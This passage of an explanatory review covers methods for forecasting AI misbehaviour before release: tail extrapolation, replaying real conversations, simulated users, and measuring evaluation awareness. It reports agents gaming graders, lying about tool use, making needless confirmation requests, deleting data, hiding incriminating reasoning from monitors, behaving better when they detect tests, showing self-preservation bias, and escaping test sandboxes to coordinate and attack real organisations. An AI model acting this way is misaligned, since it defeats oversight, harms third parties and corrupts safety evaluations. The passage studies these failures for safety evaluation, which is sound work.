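Ten scores are a small sample, so the line would be uncertain even if the true tail were perfectly straight. For a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the random error is about as large as the error from misjudging the number of deployment queries by a factor of 20. In the worked example, an error of that size would change the forecast from 0.02 to about 0.07 or 0.0035.

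The fitting method also tends to make the line too steep. When the tail is straight, a forecast for 100 times as many queries as in the test is, on average, the value one would expect for 460 times as many. In the worked example, this would roughly double the forecast. The bias grows with the length of the extrapolation, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates, and why the overestimates were larger in longer forecasts.

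The second part of the error arises because the tail may not be straight. The forecast is too low if risk rises faster than the line among the rarest queries, and too high if it rises more slowly. Extreme value theory doesn't rule out a curved tail, because it describes what happens as samples become very large, and a test of a few hundred queries may not be large enough. The bell curve in the log-normal baseline, for example, also belongs to the Gumbel case, yet its tail bends.

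A developer can partly check for this by fitting the line to a random 100 of her 1,000 test queries and forecasting the highest score among the other 900. But this check can't reveal the third source of error, a kind of query so rare that it doesn't appear in the test set.

Suppose the software company from the earlier examples tests its agent on 1,000 tasks, and the scores give the forecast in the table. In one task in 10,000, someone has mislabeled the live database "test", and the agent then has a 50% chance of deleting it. The company's test has a 90% chance of including no such task. But 100,000 real tasks will include about ten, and the true worst-case probability will be 0.5 instead of the forecast 0.02. The company's ten highest scores could fit a line perfectly and still show no sign of the problem, because they all come from ordinary mistakes.

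### An independent test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the worst-query forecast on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, using prompts that its creators had marked as toxic. A reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

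In one example, the researchers used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 other prompts, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose this example to show a large error, and it was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts. But the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set, and a developer might have to forecast for a deployment thousands of times larger than the test.

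This is a serious problem for the method, since Jones and colleagues had found that its errors were usually overestimates. The difference may come from the queries. In the original experiments, one model wrote all the queries about a substance from the same instructions, so they were probably much alike. Real users ask for many kinds of things, so a small test can more easily miss a dangerous kind. But the two teams also used different models and definitions of failure, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. Until someone does, a developer shouldn't assume that accuracy on generated queries will carry over to real ones.

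### Changing the model so that the forecast works

If common queries contain no information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until its worst failures can be forecast accurately. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error.

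Their main experiment with language models is a game in which the model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training, so a typical error was about eight times smaller. It also made the model far less likely to reveal the password. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

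Training could improve the score without making the model safer. For example, the score measures only the first word of a reply, so the model might learn to leak the password later. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version never did. A more basic limitation is that training needs examples of the rare inputs. The researchers tested their models only on kinds of input that had appeared in training, so the results don't show that training would make the forecast reliable for an attack nobody has thought of.

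### Better measurements and other routes to the tail

Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to represent harm, by replacing that sentence with their importance sampling estimates. They randomly split their 7,725 reworded queries, using 30% for testing and 70% to represent deployment. The test estimates reliably predicted the chance that the worst deployment query would exceed various thresholds.

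However, Angell and colleagues didn't fit a line to the highest scores. They predicted the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds a threshold as 1 − *F*ⁿ, where *F* is the share of test queries at or below that threshold. This prediction is zero for any threshold above the highest test result, so it can't forecast a risk greater than those already observed. Their deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and both probably contained rewordings of the same original requests. The experiment supports using better measurements, but it doesn't test long extrapolations. They suggest combining their estimates with the fitted line, which could remove the need for a fixed sentence but wouldn't reveal a kind of query missing from the test set.

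In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a form of multilevel splitting that changes the prompts to find increasingly extreme responses. Because this search produces the rare events, they didn't have to assume that a trend continues. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated the probability of extremely long replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

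But the search only works if the researchers can calculate the probability of each prompt, so they generate prompts by turning random numbers into tokens. Eshra and colleagues say their results are reference measurements for comparing models and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. To estimate that, a developer needs queries that resemble what people really ask. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting them from earlier use of a model or from a small trial release.

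## Predicting deployed behaviour by replaying real conversations

A developer that has already released one model can test the next on its large store of real user conversations. In deployment simulation, the developer removes the old model's last reply from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. If 20 of 100,000 new replies contain a false claim about a tool, the developer forecasts a rate of 20 per 100,000 after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this method at OpenAI on the company's own models.

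The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, using software that imitates the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading procedure for each kind and counts. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
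5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

When the software company replaces the language model in its agent, it could take logged tasks from the old agent, stop each one at a random instruction and let the new model continue from there.

The fifth step checks the simulation but not the graders, because a grader's mistakes distort both rates alike.

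### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour in four releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying details. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file, so the results mainly describe ordinary chats.

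Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the others involved dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulator and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

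The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to use OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, taken from real use, that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). These cases cover only harmful content, because the difficult prompts don't test for the other kinds of misbehaviour. The cases come from three releases, and only four concern GPT-5.4, although the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents both percentages as results for that model.

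The two methods differed in five of the cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned support for extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from any of the models, so the models tied. The researchers counted these ties as wrong. That seems fair, since a test that no model fails can't reveal a change, but it means the gap between 92% and 54% depends on very few cases. When they also included small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

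The researchers predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the simulator halves the behaviour's rate for both models, the predicted direction is still right, but a forecast of the rate itself would be half what it should be.

### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

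These figures are less impressive than they seem, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for using the GPT-5.2 rates as the prediction. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

The simulation has to prove its worth on the rates that change. The table gives some examples, in flagged replies per 100,000.

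| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts would have been very useful to a developer. The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The last three forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change, and the one for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

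For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* by

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*

where *K* is the number of flagged replies among *N* real ones. A lower score means that the forecast made the outcome less surprising. They averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and found no evidence that the simulation beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). It had the better score for 11 of the 20. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, it had the smaller error for eight, and among the nine steadier ones for only three.

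This score gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a single category can decide the result. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have been ahead on average. The researchers had miscopied the GPT-5.2 rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. They corrected the mistake after seeing the outcomes, and the p-value rose from 0.20 to 0.66.

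The simulation did better against the difficult prompts, giving more accurate rates than they did for six of the nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirming their registered hypothesis, because they had corrected an error in that comparison too after seeing the outcomes.

### Separating the simulator's errors from changes in use

A forecast from old conversations can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulator doesn't behave like the real product. After release, the researchers could separate the two by running a third measurement, in which GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.4's own conversations in the simulator. The error of the forecast is then a product of two ratios:

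forecast/actual = (simulated on old conversations/simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations/actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and simulator stay the same. The second measures the effect of the simulated environment, because the model and the source of its conversations stay the same. The two errors can cancel. If the old conversations double a rate and the simulator halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

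The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would still have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the state of a website on a given day. However, tool use can't fully explain calculator hacking, since the forecast for lying about tools was nearly perfect.

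A developer can measure part of this error before release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rates. GPT-5.2, for example, produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 in simulation and 56.0 in reality. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the actual 63.4. But the correction isn't reliable, since it would have improved four of the nine harmful-content forecasts in the comparison with difficult prompts and made four others worse. The simulator's error evidently changes from one model to the next, so a single scale factor for each behaviour is too simple.

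### What a replay takes over from the old model

Old conversations come from people using the old model, so they won't contain the requests people will start making when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. Williams and colleagues found that this caused only modest errors, but they studied a series of fairly similar models. They caution that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

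How people use a model also changes while the model stays the same. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between that release and the next, although the largest changes were between releases. OpenAI also altered its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and now think it may have been better to use only the most recent ones.

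The replayed conversation also includes the old model's earlier replies. Suppose the old model went along with a dubious request and the conversation got steadily worse over ten messages. The new model might have refused at the second message, but the replay still presents it with the tenth. Replay can also miss a new model's habit of gradually drawing users into trouble, because it ends after the model's first reply, which may look harmless. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. That may hold for the faults they counted, which a grader can recognise in a single reply, but it seems less likely to hold for the software company's agent, which might stop following an instruction only after hours of its own work.

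### Failures too rare for the sample

A replay can find a failure only if the sampled conversations produce it. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

An auditor needs more than one example to notice an unknown kind of misbehaviour. For their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers assumed that the auditor would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times, which leaves 0.5% for each. To stay within that limit, a behaviour has to occur 20 times on average. In about 700,000 conversations, that is a rate of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000.

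The post-release audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. Its threshold was roughly 0.003% because it had a large sample. By the same reasoning, a simulation with 200,000 conversations would have a higher threshold of 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

Both thresholds depend on the assumption that the auditor never overlooks something it has seen ten times. The only evidence for this is that the researchers showed afterwards that their audit of a simulated release would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was unusually common in that model, so this is weak evidence that the auditor would notice something subtle at a rate of one in 35,000.

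Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling to find rarer failures. A developer could also extrapolate from the riskiest conversations. Neither method would reveal a failure that occurs only with a kind of request missing from the old conversations.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying an agent's conversation requires simulating the systems the agent acts on. The new agent may open a file that the old agent never opened, and the simulator then has to produce a response. Connecting the new agent to the live systems would solve this, but the agent could then cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

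Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 took over for the last turn. The simulating model had four aids:

- a record of what happened in the original task, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sandbox where it could run commands
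- a searchable collection of real tool responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

Realism was measured by showing a judge the real and simulated endings of a task, in random order, and asking which was real. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the endings apart.

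The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed unrealistic details that the simulator also failed to recognise. A better test is whether the simulation reproduces known failure rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study does not report later rates for GPT-5.5 to test this.

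The record of the original task is least useful when the new agent does something the old one never did, which is also when new failures seem most likely.

OpenAI has since used replays in several safety reports. It used GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce harmful content, and warned that both the conversations and its own processing change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger test on agents, in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each completed the last turn of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

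Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but some of the drop in flags could come from weaker detection rather than better behaviour. The monitor relied on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. According to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

### Whether the models recognise a replay

Real conversations contain few signs of a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Many of the misclassified real conversations came from people trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

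The result was less reassuring for agents with simulated tools. In the Astra test, Astra's reasoning showed some awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. But the judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one only 42.6% of the time, which suggests that the simulated tools left some clues. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning had shown awareness of being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

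Strange tool behaviour is probably one clue that leads agents to suspect a test. A commenter on the researchers' forum post says that agents tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it, and that this also happens in real use.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they compared two models on the same kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

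*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The predictions were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, with errors 37 times larger by one measure than for the other kinds. The paper also reports an average error of only 3.6 across all kinds of misalignment, so a few extreme misses probably account for most of the larger figure. Either way, short chats from 2023 are a poor substitute for the work that people now give to agents.

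They also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The resulting ranking nearly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for severe misbehaviour in invented scenarios. This is surprising, because many WildChat conversations are trivial, and about 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure a model's general quality, in which case neither ranking is good evidence about severe failures.

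Sheahan and Carroll also worked on the main study, so their article isn't an independent replication of it. In both, OpenAI staff tested their own method against the company's private records, mostly with OpenAI models as graders. Another group could repeat the replays on WildChat with any model it can query. But to check the forecasts against real use, the developer would have to share its records with that group, or at least the measured rates.

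### Simulating the customers as well

A business that wants to see how a whole conversation develops has to simulate the users too. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian bank, did this for the agents that answer customers' questions about their cards. The bank used a simulator called Snowglobe, whose maker took part in the study. A language model played each customer and reacted to whatever the agent wrote. When the agent called a tool, for example to reissue a card, the simulator invented a plausible result consistent with earlier ones.

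One study compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. Across the versions, the simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two.

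The simulated customers weren't very realistic. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words per conversation, while simulated ones wrote 111. A quarter of the simulated conversations reached the limit of eight customer messages. Experts who read 100 transcripts correctly classified 77 of them as real or simulated.

Alcobaça and colleagues argue that a simulator can still help a company choose between versions of an agent, as long as the company then tests the chosen version on real customers. They used the simulator to develop a successor agent that handled a wider range of card requests. In simulation, the successor's first version transferred customers to a person unnecessarily in 22.4% of conversations, and its last version did so in 16.0%. In a live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the successor than with the old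 delivery agent. The trial doesn't confirm the simulated improvement, because it didn't compare the successor's first and last versions.

In a second case, the simulation was useful for showing the team what to fix, but its results were far from a forecast of the live trial. The team tried 29 configurations of openly available models in over 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5. In simulation, it failed to retrieve information properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The team revised Qwen3.5's instructions to reduce these failures before the live trial. In that trial, the model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

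The simulator invents the result of any action that would change something, so the bank's real systems are not used for those actions. Suppose the agent asks for a new card, the real server takes too long to respond, and the agent asks again. The customer may then receive two cards, but a simulated tool that always responds promptly would never reveal the problem. Alcobaça and colleagues state that delays, lasting changes to data and other side effects remain untested.

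Those side effects are the software company's main concern. A simulated database can show that the agent issued a delete command, but not whether the permissions would have blocked it or the backup would have worked, so the company has to test the permissions and backup separately.

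## When the system recognises the test or the test reaches the real world

An AI agent may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, or it may get out of the test environment and affect real systems. The first problem doesn't arise with a bridge, which carries a test load just as it would carry traffic, and the second doesn't arise with a simulated storm, which can't damage a real town.

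Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

### Asking the model

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Researchers usually score the answers by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Needham and colleagues tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

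*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The paper also found that the questions Needham's team had chosen for one model, GPT-4.1, understated some other models' scores by up to 0.08. The answers depended on which model had written the replies in the transcript, even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. A replayed conversation may therefore still contain clues from the old model's earlier replies.

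Even imperfect recognition of tests could help an unsafe model avoid detection. Suppose the model misbehaves only when a situation seems so unlike a test that just 1% of tests would meet that threshold. If its ratings of how test-like a situation is follow bell curves of equal width for tests and for real use, testers would see it misbehave 1% of the time whatever its AUROC, but it could misbehave in about 9% of real conversations at an AUROC of 0.76, 28% at 0.89 and 50% at 0.95.

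But a model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered the question during the task. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. That limit assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Reading the model's reasoning

The second method uses another AI model to search the reasoning for statements such as "this looks like a test". It measures whether the tested model thinks of this possibility without prompting, provided that the model writes it down.

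In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that such statements rose sharply during an experimental training run for OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, gives more detail. The run came before any safety training. It rewarded the model for succeeding at difficult tasks and included none of the alignment tests, but the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability.

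The model also reasoned more about how its work might be graded or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming. It began using odd words for whoever might be checking, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". The researchers found these words only by reading many samples themselves, and an automatic search could easily miss them.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had dropped by almost four-fifths.

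More recent figures have the same ambiguity. According to Forkast, Apollo found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic describes stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. Either difference could come from a change in how well the models recognise tests or in how they write down their reasoning.

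Researchers who can see only a summary of the reasoning miss even more. In a *Value Leakage* (2026) experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, a judge found clear awareness in 5.1% of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

### Examining internal activity

Researchers can also use a linear probe to look inside the network for signs that it recognises a test. They record the network's activity on prompts that mention an evaluator and on matching prompts that mention a real user, then subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and they measure how far a new prompt moves the activity along it.

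Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested a probe on six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. In the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But its scores correlated only weakly with what the models wrote (below 0.19 for every model), and for four of the six a random direction did at least as well.

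One explanation is that the models often recognise tests without saying so. Another is that the probe detects something else, such as differences in subject or style, because the test prompts came from a collection designed to measure honesty and the real ones came from public chats.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to help settle this. They trained Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam, but in 0.1% when the instructions stated that the exam was not an evaluation.

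The researchers then used three kinds of internal measurement, including ten probes, to predict when the symbol would appear. The best version of each kind had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and on one set none clearly beat chance. This is discouraging because the symbol mostly followed obvious cues such as exam-style formatting. The experiment is less informative about agents because the training probably didn't carry over to agent tasks. In two sets of these tasks, the symbol stayed rare even when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated.

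### Whether recognition grows with size

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), reports that evaluation awareness increases with model size. They applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the probes' accuracy rose with size along a regular curve. However, they left the Qwen family out of the main analysis. Its results didn't show the increase, and they suspected that the Qwen models had seen test material in training.

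Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back and tested more model sizes per family. In Qwen 2.5 the AUROC rose to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions. A smooth law for forecasting evaluation awareness from model size alone therefore looks unlikely.

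The evidence that recognition grows with general capability is better, since Li and colleagues found an increase within all three companies' model families. But those models differ in training as well as size, and in the o3 run, training raised stated awareness while the size stayed the same.

The cues that models use to recognise a test may also change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned formatting or artificial details, such as made-up names. In models of around 12 billion, about 60% did, and most of the rest involved remembering known tests or working out the prompt's purpose. A team that removes suspicious details until a small model stops recognising the test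 could therefore leave clues that a larger model would use.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can check this by altering the recognition and seeing whether the behaviour changes. One method, called steering, adds or removes a direction in the network's activity while it runs.

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that suppressing one direction associated with testing led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The altered model misbehaved more often than the unaltered Opus 4.5, but not more often than Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase. The ordinary tests apparently made Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it was.

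Other models react differently. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering a version of Llama with 49 billion parameters. Suppressing the model's awareness of the test barely changed a measure of its bias towards preserving itself, but inducing awareness lowered the measure from 56.7% to 39.9%. Perhaps the model seldom recognised the test, so there was little awareness to suppress. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of awareness in open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. But these edits change only the text, and a model could still recognise the test internally.

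Steering has its own weaknesses. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B towards sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. A model that behaves differently in a test may therefore be trying to give researchers what they seem to expect rather than scheming. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera trained seven models to detect steering, and the best detected it 95.5% of the time. This doesn't show that models without this training can detect steering, but testers shouldn't assume that it goes unnoticed.

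Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a simulation might behave worse because it expects no real consequences. It might also fail on purpose. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model reads in its instructions that a high score will prevent its deployment. Between the end of the experimental run and the release of o3, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the second result meant that safety training had worked or that the model had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

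Developers sometimes conclude that a test has become useless. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often stated that it was being tested and had probably recognised this in other cases without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### What this does to a series of models

Suppose that three AI models of increasing capability all misbehave in 10% of real situations, but never when they recognise a test. If they recognise 10%, 50% and 90% of tests respectively, testers will measure misbehaviour rates of 9%, 5% and 1%. The more capable models will seem safer, although all three misbehave equally often in real use. A developer who extended this trend to the next model would greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use.

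The distortion also appears when a company keeps one model and simplifies its surroundings. Suppose an agent is dishonest 10% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a toy file system as a test 90% of the time, a sandbox 50% and a full copy of the company's systems 10%, its measured rates of dishonesty would be 1%, 5% and 9%. The agent would look more honest in simpler surroundings, and every test would understate its dishonesty in real use.

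In the earlier example, the software company predicted ten attempted wrongful deletions on its copied systems and saw forty. The copy might be more confusing than the sandbox, or the agent might have been more careful in the sandbox because it recognised the test. The company could check by adding some of the sandbox's giveaway details to the copied systems and running the same tasks again. If the attempts fell, recognition would be the likely cause.

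The company could also try to correct the measured rate by dividing it by the share of tests that the agent did not recognise. But the result depends on how the company measures recognition. For a model like Opus 4.6, a measured rate of 1% becomes 1.02% if the company counts only the recognition the model mentioned, and 1.83% if it uses the model's answers when asked. Small errors in measuring recognition matter far more at higher levels, since the correction is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. The correction also assumes that recognition always prevents misbehaviour, which the steering experiments don't support.

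### Tests that reached real systems

Testers who make an environment more realistic often give the agent more ways to affect the outside world. In 2026, two developers found that agents had done so during tests.

From 11 to 13 July, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

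METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. This resembles the metagaming in the o3 run, where the model increasingly searched its environment for a grader. An agent that aims for a high score has a reason to search beyond the task, and it can reach real systems if the environment isn't fully isolated.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during its own tests, some dating back to April. The company had misconfigured the test environments, and harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

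Engineers are supposed to be able to trust some parts of a test, including its isolation, without understanding the agent. These incidents show that they have to test the isolation too, because a configuration mistake can remove it. The Hugging Face case also undermines the statistics, because formulas such as the rule of three assume independent runs, and runs by 1,200 agents that share messages are not independent.

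Showing that escapes are rare also takes so many runs that one may well occur during testing. By the rule of three, a company needs about 300,000 runs without an escape to show with 95% confidence that an agent escapes from its test environment no more than once in 100,000 runs. But if the true rate is one in 100,000, that many runs have a 95% chance of including at least one escape. When an escape could do serious damage, the company can't safely measure the escape rate this way.

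An escape from the test environment could do more harm if the agent has recognised that it is being tested. An agent that believes everything around it is simulated may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise.

### How much realism a test needs

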